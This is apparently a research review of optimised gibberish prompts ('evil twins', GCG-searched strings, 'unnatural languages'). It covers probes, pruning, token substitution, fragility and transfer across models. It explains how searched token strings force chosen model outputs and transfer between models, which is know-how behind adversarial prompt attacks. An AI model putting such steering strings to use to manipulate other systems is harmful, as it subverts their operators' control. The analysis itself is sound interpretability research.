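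### Rare words and one influential token

Before looking inside the models, Melamed and colleagues measured how much each token in the twins matters. They removed each token in turn and computed the KL divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one. A higher divergence means the output depends more on that token.

| Prompt | Model | Three most influential tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | word-stories | "." (14.80), "Tom" (7.65), "played" (2.13) |
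| Its twin | word-stories | "." (16.23), "Bee" (2.75), "dancers" (0.74) |
| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | Pythia-1.4b | "." (4.00), "Construct" (2.04), "book" (1.74) |
| Its twin | Pythia-1.4b | "?)." (3.68), "URL" (2.65), ":**" (0.77) |

In both natural prompts and twins, the most influential token generally had far more effect than the rest. It was often punctuation at the end. Deleting the full stop after "in the grass", for example, completely changes the model's prediction, because the model then has to finish the sentence before starting the next one. *Evil twins are not that evil* also found that the last token of an optimised prompt can rarely be removed.

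Nouns made up the largest share of the twins' tokens almost everywhere in this ranking, except at the top rank in base models, where punctuation did. Natural prompts depended on nouns and punctuation too. The labels came from spaCy, a program for tagging ordinary text, so they are doubtful for fragments like "onas" in the middle of gibberish. The analysis did not show a clear difference between natural prompts and twins.

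The natural prompts and their twins differed in word frequencies. In ordinary language, these roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. A few words like "the" therefore make up much of any text. The natural prompts showed this pattern, but the twins had too few very frequent tokens.

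One way to summarise the difference is normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies divided by the value it would have if all tokens were equally frequent. Four tokens with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits out of a possible 2, so their normalised entropy is 0.875, compared with 1 for equal shares.

| Normalised entropy | Natural prompts | Evil twins |
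|---|---|---|
| word-stories | 0.7102 | 0.8968 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.7988 | 0.9338 |

The twins' tokens were also rarer in the training data of these two models, the only ones whose training data the researchers had. The researchers suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so may give a stronger signal during the search. They connect this to "glitch tokens", which models handle badly because those tokens hardly occurred in training.

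The rare tokens may instead be a by-product of the search. Most tokens in a model's vocabulary are rare, and the search does not favour common ones. If most positions in a twin barely affect the output, almost any token can fill them, and it will usually be a rare one. Comparing the rarity of the most and least influential tokens would help to decide between the two explanations, but the study ranked tokens only by grammatical category. If the rare tokens are mostly a by-product, a probe that responds to them may reveal little about how the twin works.

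### Training a probe on the last position

The probe takes three steps, which the researchers repeat for each layer.

1. They run a prompt through the model and record the layer's output at the last token. This is the residual stream at that position, a list of numbers that they call features.
2. They average each feature over the natural prompts and over the twins, and rank the features by the difference between the two averages.
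3. They train a logistic regression classifier on only the top-ranked features. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is a twin.

A feature that averages 0.9 for natural prompts and 0.1 for twins has a difference of 0.8, so it ranks above a feature with averages of 0.5 and 0.4. These quantities differ from those in the OPT study, which counted units inside the feed-forward blocks.

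The probes separated twins from natural prompts with what Melamed and colleagues call high accuracy, even when they used very few features. The paper's text gives no percentages and does not explain how the researchers split the prompts between training and testing. Still, the result held across models from several families, and it supports the activation claim for prompts with similar outputs, which the OPT study could not do.

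A probe could do well by telling the prompts' last tokens apart, without using anything about how the model processed the rest of the prompt. Both natural prompts in the table above end in a full stop, as does one of the twins, but the other twin ends in "?).", which is a single token in Pythia's vocabulary. In the early layers, the residual stream at the last position still consists largely of the last token's embedding. Later layers add to it, but information about that token can remain.

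A probe may also be able to identify the twins by their length, if the activations carry information about position. The search fixes the number of tokens in advance, and both word-stories twins printed in the paper have 20 tokens, while their natural prompts have 11. The paper does not mention any control for length or for the last token. A simple control would be to use pairs of equal length, append the same neutral token to every prompt, and take the activations at that token.

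For the eight instruction-tuned models, the researchers may have done something like the first half of this without presenting it as a control. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template, which puts fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. If the researchers used such templates and recorded activations at the end, every input to a given model ended in the same token, so a probe could not rely on that token's identity. The paper does not say whether they did this, but the layer-by-layer results contain a hint.

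### The puzzle of the random prompts

Melamed and colleagues also trained probes on two baseline comparisons. In one, the probes had to distinguish natural prompts from other natural prompts, and their accuracy was close to chance. This means the probes did not simply fit accidental patterns that would separate any two groups of prompts.

The other baseline compared natural prompts with randomly generated ones, and accuracy was again near chance. This is very surprising. If the random prompts are tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, they should be easy to distinguish from English. Few of them would end in a full stop, so in a base model the last token alone should be enough to identify many of them.

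Taken at face value, this would be the paper's most important result. It would mean that the probe groups random gibberish, but not optimised gibberish, with English, and so responds to something particular to strings selected by a search. The OPT study could not establish that because it had no such baseline.

But the paper does not explain how the researchers generated the random prompts. These prompts may have been closer to ordinary text than truly random ones would be. Or the probe for this baseline may have reused the features that best separated natural prompts from twins, which might be poor at detecting random text. It would be unwise to rely on the result until someone reproduces it with a documented procedure.

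A probe trained to distinguish twins from random strings with the same length and last tokens would be more informative than either baseline. Both groups would be disordered, so success would point to an effect of the search. The study reports no such comparison.

### Zeroing the features that differ

The probes had identified features that differ between the two types of prompt, so the researchers could test whether these features matter. They expected the features to matter more for twins, because earlier work, including their own, had found that optimised prompts are often more sensitive than natural ones to changes in their tokens. They hypothesised that optimised prompts would also be more sensitive to changes inside the model.

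They set the top-ranked features of one layer to zero, ran the rest of the model, and compared the ten most probable next tokens with the original ten. If seven tokens were in both lists, the overlap was 70%. As a baseline, they zeroed randomly chosen features.

Zeroing the top features did much more damage than zeroing random ones. But in most layers of each model, it harmed natural prompts and twins about equally, which contradicted the hypothesis. The exceptions were mainly in the first and last layers of some models. The researchers say zeroing seems to affect twins more strongly in the later layers, but they don't treat this as a general pattern.

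*Intriguing properties of language models*, a web page on a George Washington University group's research, summarises the finding under the heading "No causally distinct subspace". The text below makes the more cautious claim that the evidence does not support a simple dedicated subspace (a set of features reserved for optimised prompts) that could explain by itself why these prompts work.

This is the best evidence so far on the dependence claim, and it is negative. If the model handled twins through features it did not need for English, zeroing those features should have damaged the twins and mostly spared the natural prompts. No comparable causal evidence supports the suggestion of separate pathways in OPT.

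The test is limited because its ranking uses only the difference between averages and doesn't account for how much a feature varies. Features with large values throughout can therefore rank highly, and setting a large value to zero disturbs the model more than setting a small one to zero. This could explain some of the gap between top and random features. It could also explain some of the equal damage, because such a disturbance would probably harm any prompt.

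The test also removes single features, but a model can spread information over combinations of features. In a separate project, which George Washington University describes on the same page, the group trained transformers on tasks such as sorting. When they erased the direction in the activations that carried an intermediate result, the share of sequences that the model sorted perfectly fell from 96.8% to zero. Erasing the direction that separates twins from natural prompts would test more strictly whether the twins have their own subspace.

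Zeroing a feature may also do equal damage to both types of prompt even if the model uses the feature differently for each. Suppose a feature is +2 for natural prompts and −2 for their twins. It will rank near the top, and zeroing it changes its value by 2 in both cases. The outputs may get equally worse even if the positive and negative values have quite different effects on later layers. So the test provides little evidence for or against the computation claim, that the model follows a different procedure for each type.

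Activation patching would get closer to an answer, by copying the twin's values for these features into the run on the natural prompt and checking whether the output changes. If the output stayed the same, the difference the probe detects would be irrelevant to it. If the output changed a lot, the twin's values would produce the original output only in combination with the rest of the twin's activations. Evil twins are well suited to this test because each comes with a natural prompt that has nearly the same output, but the researchers did not try it.

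### Different in the middle, alike at the end

The last experiment compares the two prompts layer by layer. A model normally converts only the final layer's residual stream into probabilities for the next token. Melamed and colleagues applied that conversion to the output of every layer at the last position, which gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there. They then computed the KL divergence between the natural prompt's distribution and the twin's.

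In the instruction-tuned models, the two distributions were similar in the early layers, gradually diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, they tended to differ more from the start, but also converged sharply near the end.

Chat templates could explain the early-layer difference between base and instruction-tuned models more simply than a change in how tuned models begin to process gibberish. If the instruction-tuned models received their prompts in templates, the last token of the input was the same for both prompts of a pair, so the early layers would give similar distributions. In the base models, one prompt might end in a full stop and the other in "?).", and the distributions would differ immediately. The influence ranking fits this explanation, because final punctuation dominated the top rank only in base models, and in a template the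 model would no longer predict from the prompt's last token.

This is an inference from the pattern of results. If it is right, the activation claim would be considerably stronger for instruction-tuned models than for base models, because the probes also worked on instruction-tuned models, where they could not have relied on the last token.

The convergence at the end partly follows from how the twins were chosen. The search selected them for producing nearly the same output, which comes from the final layer, so the distributions have to be similar there. The experiment shows that they become similar only late in the model. The researchers infer from this that the later layers are mainly responsible for aligning the two representations. That may be true, but predictions for ordinary text also take their final form in the final layers. In addition, the conversion step is designed for the last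 layer's output, so a difference measured in a middle layer may not correspond to any difference that the model uses.

The late convergence fits two separate procedures that arrive at the same answer, but it fits equally well with a single procedure that needs most of the network to extract the same request from different words. If there is a single procedure, two differently worded English prompts should also diverge in the middle layers and converge at the end. The study did not include that comparison, so the divergence in the middle layers supports only the activation claim.

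Finding suitable English pairs would take some work, because all of GPT-4's suggestions in the five printed examples had divergences above the cut-off of 10. The closest matches that Melamed and colleagues found with their fluency penalty would be a reasonable place to start.

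## Removing, replacing and shuffling tokens

The Barcelona group that had suggested a distinct pathway in OPT was later joined by Nathanaël Carraz Rakotonirina. The researchers deleted, replaced and rearranged tokens in both optimised prompts and ordinary English, and checked whether the model still wrote the same text. The changes had similar effects on both types of prompt, so the group came to lean towards a shared pathway in *Evil twins are not that evil*, a workshop paper of November 2025.

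### One continuation from English and from gibberish

The main experiments used Pythia-6.9B, a base model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers took random stretches of Wikipedia text and had the model continue each one, always choosing the most probable next token. They dropped continuations that resembled the real text, because the model might have memorised that text. Then they used a variant of GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that would make the model write exactly the same continuation.

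This gave 208 triples, each with a natural prompt, an optimised prompt and a shared continuation. The natural prompts averaged 39 tokens and the continuations about eight. In one triple, the natural prompt ends with `Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote, "` and the model continues "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." It writes the same sentence after `pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry "`, where the question mark stands for a character that is hard to print.

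Here a match means that a single continuation agrees word for word, whereas the 17-model study compared probabilities over many sampled continuations. The probabilities behind matching continuations can still differ a lot, because the model outputs the most likely token whether its probability is 90% or only slightly higher than that of the second most likely.

The researchers repeated the main experiments on Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-12B, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-Instruct, with between 104 and 2,473 optimised prompts per model.

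### Tokens the prompt can do without

To prune a prompt, the researchers tried deleting each token in turn, kept one of the shortened prompts that still produced the same continuation, and repeated this until no further deletion worked. They could shorten 73.2% of the optimised prompts, removing an average of 2.6 of the ten tokens from each of these, or just under a fifth of all tokens across all the optimised prompts. In the film example, `pulls Ryan critics embry "` is enough to produce the same continuation.

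This is probably because the search has to fill ten slots even when fewer would do. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the pruned tokens but only 24.1% of those that stayed. So some of the gibberish is padding, although many strange tokens remain after pruning.

The researchers could shorten 60% of prompts in three of the other models and 86% in Pythia-12B, but only 27% in OLMo-7B-Instruct, where prompts lost an average of 0.4 tokens. That model was the only instruction-tuned one of the six, so padding may explain much less about optimised prompts in chat models.

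The researchers also write that the model ignores the prunable tokens, but the test can't show this. Deleting a token may shift the probabilities considerably without changing which word is most probable.

The last token could almost never be pruned, and it tends to fit what follows. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimised prompts never occur in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. But the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is typically about as common there as pairs in natural text. In the film example, the last token is the opening quotation mark, as in the English prompt.

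This makes sense for a model that predicts from the last position. But Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, 2023) had already found a similar pattern in BERT, which reads in both directions. Deleting the last token of a five-token AutoPrompt string did far more damage than deleting any other. The answer blank came directly after that token, so being next to the answer may matter more than the direction of reading.

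### Fillers and key tokens

Next, the researchers replaced each token in the pruned prompts with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. They call the substitutes that leave the continuation unchanged a token's equivalent set. Of the tokens, 76.4% had at least one equivalent. The average was 303, but the median was only 15, because a minority of tokens have very many equivalents.

A *filler* can't simply be removed, but hundreds of unrelated tokens can replace it, often word fragments, numbers or common surnames such as Smith and Moore. The researchers suggest that a number may work as a filler when the continuation depends on there being some quantity or date, whatever its value. *Key tokens* have few equivalents, and these tend to be related in meaning, as when "Irish" replaces "Ireland" or "Iran" replaces "Tehran". There is no sharp boundary between the two types, though the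 printed examples use 50 equivalents as the dividing line.

One of the more readable prompts shows how this works:

`stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides`

Pythia continued the prompt with "to sell it to pay off her debts." The last token, "decides", leads naturally into "to sell". When the researchers replaced "Anne" with "Im", the model wrote "to sell it to a wealthy collector", which keeps the sale but drops the woman and her debts. When they replaced "creditors" with a pair of brackets, it wrote "to take a break from her work and go for a walk." Without the creditors, Anne has no reason to sell anything. Even "stylish" and "1876" had survived the pruning, so deleting either would change the continuation.

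The prompt is more like a set of notes for a story than an arbitrary code that happens to produce a sentence, and the model uses the notes roughly as a person would.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found similar hints in chat models. They used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made Llama-2-chat and Vicuna write a chosen sentence. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens came from that sentence. But prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences.

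People can also partly tell which tokens matter. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, four annotators labelled tokens as important or unimportant after seeing the prompt and its continuation. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 equivalents, compared with 35 for the others. (The paper's main text gives 15 for the others, but that is the median for all tokens, so it is probably a slip.) On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63% of the time, where coin flips would give 12.5%. But the annotators had designed the study and already knew the continuation, so this doesn't show that people could tell which tokens matter from the prompt alone.

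About 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, and these are the most informative. One gibberish prompt containing "Phoenix" produced the continuation "making it the largest city in Arizona". When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", the model wrote "Canada" instead of "Arizona". A prompt that only pushed the model towards a fixed answer would still have produced "Arizona".

However, that example is unusually clean. The researchers found that the new token was closer in meaning to the new word in the continuation than to the old one in 59% of cases. For the original token the figure was 48%, about what would be expected by chance. So the parts of an optimised prompt have a modest tendency to contribute their own meanings.

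### The same edits on English

The natural prompts turned out to be far easier to prune.

| Pythia-6.9B | Optimised prompts | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 10 | 39 |
| Share of prompts that could be shortened | 73.2% | over 99.5% |
| Tokens removed, averaged over all prompts | 1.9 | 23.8 |
| BLEU after shuffling all tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU after shuffling all but the last | 0.06 | 0.03 |

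On average, the researchers could remove 61% of a natural prompt without changing a word of the continuation, and 95% of the prompts lost some of their last ten tokens. One prompt ends "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model still continued it with "of which would come from the Treasury" after the researchers removed "the Government for". Many pruned prompts read like telegrams, and some like lists of unrelated tokens. The last token was even harder to remove than in optimised prompts. When the researchers replaced tokens, they again found fillers and key tokens.

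BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 1. The researchers had expected that the last token would need to stay in place but that the others would work as keywords in any order. Keeping the last token in place helped slightly, but the scores remained close to zero. The researchers suspect that shuffling breaks up short sequences that belong together, including words that the tokenizer has split. Of the neighbouring pairs that occur in the Pile in either order, 60.5% were more common there in the order used by the prompt, which suggests that the prompts have a little local word order.

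The researchers infer from these parallels that models process both types of prompt in the same general way. They suggest that models may rely on a simplified version of language in which many tokens have no grammatical function. If so, a search can find gibberish that works because a prompt does not need the full structure of a sentence.

The 61% figure needs careful interpretation because the pruning was an automated search that tried every possible deletion at each step and kept one that preserved the output. Deleting 61% of the tokens at random would probably ruin most prompts. The pruned natural prompts are, in a sense, optimised prompts that started out as English, so it is less surprising that they look and behave like the others. But the pruning also supports the researchers' view, because it shows that a normal sentence can be reduced to near-gibberish in small steps while the model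 keeps giving the same answer.

The shuffling results are much weaker evidence about shared processing. All the scores are so low that there is little room for a difference to appear, and a sensible continuation in different words would also score close to zero.

### Similar reactions, possibly different units

The researchers recorded no activations in these experiments. They also did not withdraw the earlier finding, and in their review of previous work they still summarise it as showing that optimised prompts often follow distinct pathways. Both results can be true, although they sound contradictory.

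Editing a prompt can show which tokens affect the output, but not which parts of the network produce that effect. For example, a hypothetical model could have two copies of a unit that recognises Antarctic place names, one for English text and one for text containing an "=". If a prompt of each kind included the island name "Lavoisier", deleting it would ruin both answers, and replacing it with another Antarctic island would ruin neither. Every edit to the name would have the same effect on both prompts, even though they depend on different units.

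The importance of the last token is particularly weak evidence for shared units. That token matters largely because the model makes its prediction there, so it would matter even if the two pathways were entirely separate.

Low activation overlap doesn't rule out a shared route to the answer, so the new experiments don't affect the activation claim and provide little evidence about the dependence claim. They do count against a strong version of the computation claim, in which gibberish works by some means unrelated to what its tokens mean, because the "Toronto" and "creditors" replacements are hard to explain on that view.

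Cherepanova and Zou compared activations by taking the last layer's output at the last token and reducing it to two dimensions for plotting. In Llama-2-chat, successful optimised prompts, random token strings and English prompts of the form "Repeat this sentence" formed separate clusters. In Vicuna, the optimised prompts lay between the random strings and the English prompts.

The probes in the 17-model study left it unclear whether optimised prompts differ internally from other gibberish. Here they form separate clusters from random strings, but the clusters may only reflect different replies, because the last layer determines the model's next word. Random strings usually led to a reply that the question made no sense, while the successful optimised prompts led to the chosen sentence.

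Pruning offers a better way to connect the two lines of research. It produces a series of prompts, from full English to a few terse words, that all lead to the same continuation. One could record the activations at each step and measure their overlap with those for the original sentence. If the overlap fell to the level found for optimised prompts, the low overlap in OPT would look like an effect of disorder. If it stayed high at every step, the case for something special about optimised prompts would be stronger.

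### Are optimised prompts more fragile?

Several studies report that small edits break optimised prompts, which might suggest that these prompts depend on a delicate quirk of the network. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing one random token made over 70% of their successful prompts fail (over 80%, according to their introduction). Changing two or more tokens made over 90% fail, and removing all the punctuation made 97% fail.

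This can be consistent with the finding that 73.2% of optimised prompts can lose a token, because that figure counts prompts with *at least one* dispensable token, and the pruning searches for it. If about a fifth of the tokens are dispensable, deleting one at random should break the prompt roughly four times in five, which is close to what Cherepanova and Zou observed in other models with longer prompts.

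They also did not apply the same edits to natural prompts, so their figures can't show that optimised prompts are more fragile than natural ones. A prompt counted as successful only if the model wrote the exact target sentence. A natural prompt such as "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target sentence with a word missing, would presumably often fail as well.

Melamed and colleagues compared evil twins with the original prompts by replacing each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed. It generally changed more for the twins. They concluded that twins depend on all their tokens in a way that natural prompts do not, though they had expected some of the twins' strange tokens to be irrelevant.

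This is compatible with the existence of fillers. A token in a pruned optimised prompt has on average 303 equivalents among 10,000 candidates, so a randomly chosen substitute preserves the continuation only about 3% of the time. Replacing even a filler with a fixed substitute, such as the unknown-token marker, would therefore nearly always do some damage. Melamed and colleagues' measure is also more sensitive, because it registers changes in probability that don't alter the most likely continuation.

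The evidence on word order is less clear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) tested RoBERTa-large on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On one dataset, shuffling the prompt tokens lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2% with AutoPrompt strings, but only from 95.1% to 92.7% with a handwritten prompt.

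This comparison tells us very little about natural language, because the model given the handwritten prompt hardly needed a prompt on this dataset. The researchers had trained that model's weights on the task with the prompt, whereas the AutoPrompt strings had to work with an unchanged model. The handwritten prompt also consisted only of a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma placed around the two sentences, and accuracy was still 94.6% with all three deleted.

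Ishibashi and colleagues call optimised prompts highly sensitive to token deletion in their abstract but relatively robust to it in their conclusion. On the first dataset, deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on its position. On the second, the AutoPrompt strings were only 37.7% accurate before any alteration, barely better than guessing among three answers.

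Rakotonirina and colleagues found that AutoPrompt strings for factual questions kept 23% to 36% of their accuracy after their tokens were shuffled, though they did not shuffle handwritten prompts for comparison. The strings that transferred best between models were slightly less sensitive to order than those found on BERT alone.

Melamed and colleagues compared natural prompts with their optimised twins and found that the relative effect of shuffling depended on the model. In all seven Pythia models, practically every natural prompt was more sensitive to shuffling than its twin. The same was true of 97% of prompts in Phi-2 and 63% to 84% in Gemma, but of only 39% to 52% in Vicuna and 25% in Mistral. Pythia and Phi-2 are base models, while the Gemma, Vicuna and Mistral versions were trained to follow instructions, so that training may matter as much as the model family, but five families are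 too few to tell. The BLEU scores for Pythia-6.9B also show optimised prompts keeping slightly more of their continuation after a shuffle.

Optimised prompts are probably more fragile when someone deletes or replaces a token, but no general rule holds for reordering. The simplest explanation for the fragility to deletion and replacement is that English is redundant. A person writes articles, modifiers and repeated cues that the model can often do without, while a search limited to ten tokens has far less room for spare ones. The Barcelona group reports that longer optimised prompts mainly contained more useless tokens, and that shorter ones usually failed to produce the continuation.

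This kind of fragility can arise without a distinct internal mechanism. If a natural prompt is pruned until removing any remaining token would change the continuation, it is just as vulnerable to deletion.

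## Scrambled texts that models can still read

Pruning turns English into near-gibberish by deleting words. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, mostly kept the words of a sentence but put them among brackets, code and scraps of other languages. Models could often still answer questions about the result, including models that weren't used in the search that produced the text. The researchers argue that such strings work because of features that language models in general can use, rather than a glitch in one network. If they are right, this counts against the idea that each network has its own accidental pathway for gibberish.

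### A search for strings that translate back

Duan and colleagues scored a string x by how well models could recover the original sentence S from it:

maximise over x: the sum over models M and tasks t of log P_M(S | x, t)

Here t is an instruction to reconstruct the sentence, for example by translating x into natural language. The objective is close to that of Cherepanova and Zou, whose strings contained very few words from the target sentence. The main difference is that the optimisation here starts from the shuffled words of S, with exclamation marks inserted at random.

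The search works like GCG, except that it uses the gradients of several models, each producing its own shortlist of replacement tokens. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, the program converts the resulting variants back to plain text, then keeps the one with the best total score across the models. The researchers used two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B.

One of their sentences was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." After some opening brackets and symbols, the optimised version continues:

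`The\\,\\stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20%`

The rest is mostly scraps of code around the name "GoldMine". The terms "stock", "price", "last", "week" and "20%" also remain. "Increased" is gone, so a reader can no longer tell whether the price rose or fell, but a question like "How much did the price increase?" would supply the missing word.

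As a check, the researchers had the strings translated back into English. The translation exactly matched the original for 56% of one dataset and 66% of the other, which means many strings had lost or changed something.

### Plain questions about scrambled facts

In the main test, the model received an optimised text followed by a question in ordinary English. SynContextQA contains 100 short statements that GPT-3.5 generated about fictional companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. SimGSM8K contains 100 relatively easy school maths problems that require a model to combine several numbers correctly. The two baselines were the natural text and the search's starting point, which is the shuffled text with symbols inserted.

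| Accuracy | SynContextQA: natural | Optimised | Shuffled | SimGSM8K: natural | Optimised | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (in the search) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B (in the search) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
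| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five not in the search | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The shuffled baseline shows how well a model can do just by spotting words. If the question is which company launched an initiative and the text contains only one company name, word order hardly matters. That probably explains why models answered about half of the SynContextQA questions correctly from shuffled text. The maths problems are a better test of comprehension. On those, models were twice as accurate with the optimised strings as with shuffled text, but still far less accurate than with natural text.

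On the maths problems, the five models not used in the search kept about 61% of their accuracy on natural text, while Mistral and Vicuna, which were used in it, kept only about 42%. This is surprising because a method tuned to the quirks of those two models should have worked best on them. Stronger models are probably just better at working out what a garbled problem means.

Individual figures are less reliable than the averages. When Duan and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the text in one turn and the question in the next, its accuracy on the optimised SynContextQA texts rose from 0.63 to 0.84, but its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 0.50 to 0.40.

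Models can read these texts without chat training. After eight worked examples in plain English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 38% and 42% of the optimised maths problems, about half as many as they solved in natural text.

### Training on scrambled instructions

The researchers also tested whether models can learn from such text. They used GPT-4 to shorten the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and searched for an optimised version of each. Then they fine-tuned three models on the optimised instructions, leaving the answers in normal English. GPT-4o compared their responses with those of models trained on the natural instructions. The win rates were 49.8% for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would be a tie.

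One control replaced the instructions with random tokens, and the other left them empty. The scores below are overall averages on MixEval, a set of questions with known answers.

| Trained on | Natural | Optimised | Random | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.499 | 0.516 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.526 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.627 | 0.631 |

Models trained with no instructions did fairly well, presumably because good answers alone teach a model a lot about how to respond. Optimised instructions beat empty ones by only two or three points in the two smaller models, but by a more convincing margin of almost 12 points in Llama-3-70B.

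So the optimised instructions contain usable information about the task. But this is weak evidence about how a model processes gibberish, because a topic word is a good clue to the answer whether or not the instruction is scrambled. Fine-tuning also changes the network, and the question is about the pathways it had before.

In a slightly more informative experiment, models fine-tuned on optimised maths problems solved 31.8% of new optimised problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on natural problems, 11.9% for those trained on random tokens and 14.5% for those trained on empty questions. The researchers conclude that the optimised strings share unnatural patterns that models can learn, but the models may simply have become better at finding numbers in clutter.

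### Is the rest only noise?

Duan and colleagues suggest that a model reads these strings by filtering out irrelevant tokens and then using the context, especially the question, to infer how the remaining words fit together.

To test the filtering, they deleted tokens one at a time from the optimised maths problems and measured how far this moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's final-layer vector at the last position. Deleting a token that came from the original problem usually moved the vector further than deleting one that didn't. Like the experiments that sorted tokens into fillers and key tokens, this test gives causal evidence only about the input. The measure also counts movement that doesn't change the model's answer.

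Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled text already contains every word of the original. A model that only picked out the keywords should do at least as well with the shuffled text as with the optimised string. Yet the search raised average accuracy on SynContextQA from 0.54 to 0.80 in models that weren't used in the search. The search must have improved the word order or added helpful tokens.

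One printed example suggests that some of the apparent noise helps. The sentence "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" became a string that includes "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", which resembles a German word for packaging material. Near the end it also has "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse", which fit the reconstruction task the search was optimising for. Deleting these and repeating the questions would show whether they matter.

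The researchers also compared their strings with a simpler way of making text unnatural, which keeps only the most influential tokens of the original. With 70% of the tokens kept, four models solved 12% to 25% of the maths problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the optimised strings. The printed example weakens this as evidence that the optimised strings contain something better than keywords. The original problem asks for the total number of arms on seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14. The shortened version omits the 14, so no model could work out the total, whereas the optimised version keeps all three numbers.

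In the same experiment, inserting random tokens into the shortened texts hardly changed accuracy, which was then between 16% and 28%. This supports the filtering account, but accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

### Measurements of word order inside the model

The evidence that models internally rearrange the words is much weaker. Duan and colleagues compared internal vectors for the natural and optimised texts while adding the question one token at a time. The vectors became much more similar once the relevant part of the question was added, and the researchers took this to mean that the model was inferring how the keywords should be organised.

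A simpler explanation for the growing similarity is that both inputs end in the same question. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a later question can't change the vectors at the text's positions. The increase must therefore come from the question's positions. Two inputs that end in the same words would probably become more similar even if the model had understood nothing. Adding the same question to two unrelated texts would show how much of the effect this accounts for.

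They also converted the vectors of intermediate layers into words, much as Melamed and colleagues did in the 17-model study. For the input "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", the decoded words included "receives a salary", which is closer to normal English. But this is one of only two examples they printed, and they had already removed the noise from both inputs.

Finally, they trained a probe on ordinary English to predict grammatical structure from the model's activations, then applied it to the EcoGardens string. Part of the resulting tree could be read as a sensible sentence about EcoGardens launching something. But such a probe produces a tree for any input, and the researchers picked out the meaningful part afterwards.

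None of these experiments changes an activation inside the model, so they don't test the dependence claim. But they make it plausible that the model uses the ordinary meanings of the surviving words, which counts against the strongest form of the computation claim.

The shuffled texts were disordered but had not been selected by a search, so they could also have served as the control that the OPT study lacked. But the comparison of internal vectors included only the natural and optimised versions.

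### Unnatural, but full of familiar words

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the optimised strings inevitably contain tokens from the original, and report that performance was much worse when they excluded those tokens and started the search without them. *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), NUS Computing's news item about the study, describes unnatural language as having no recognisable words, although the string it prints includes "GoldMine".

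This limits what the results show about gibberish in general. A person could guess that the GoldMine string was about a company's stock price. Earlier models also tolerated scrambled text. *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) reported that for 98.7% of the examples in one dataset, at least one reordering of the words still led to the correct label. Some reorderings would succeed by luck, since there were many of them and only three possible labels, but the paper found this insensitivity to word order even in networks older than the transformer.

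### What transfer between models rules out

Many strings work on networks other than the one they were optimised for, which they shouldn't if they depended on accidental connections in that network. Melamed and colleagues tried their 100 evil twins from Vicuna-7b on 13 other models. GPT-4 rated 71 of Vicuna-7b's own responses as faithful answers to the original prompts, compared with 75 of Gemini Pro's, 62 of GPT-4's and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Many of these twins also contain words that hint at the original prompt, such as "aerate soil" or "data model for a driver".

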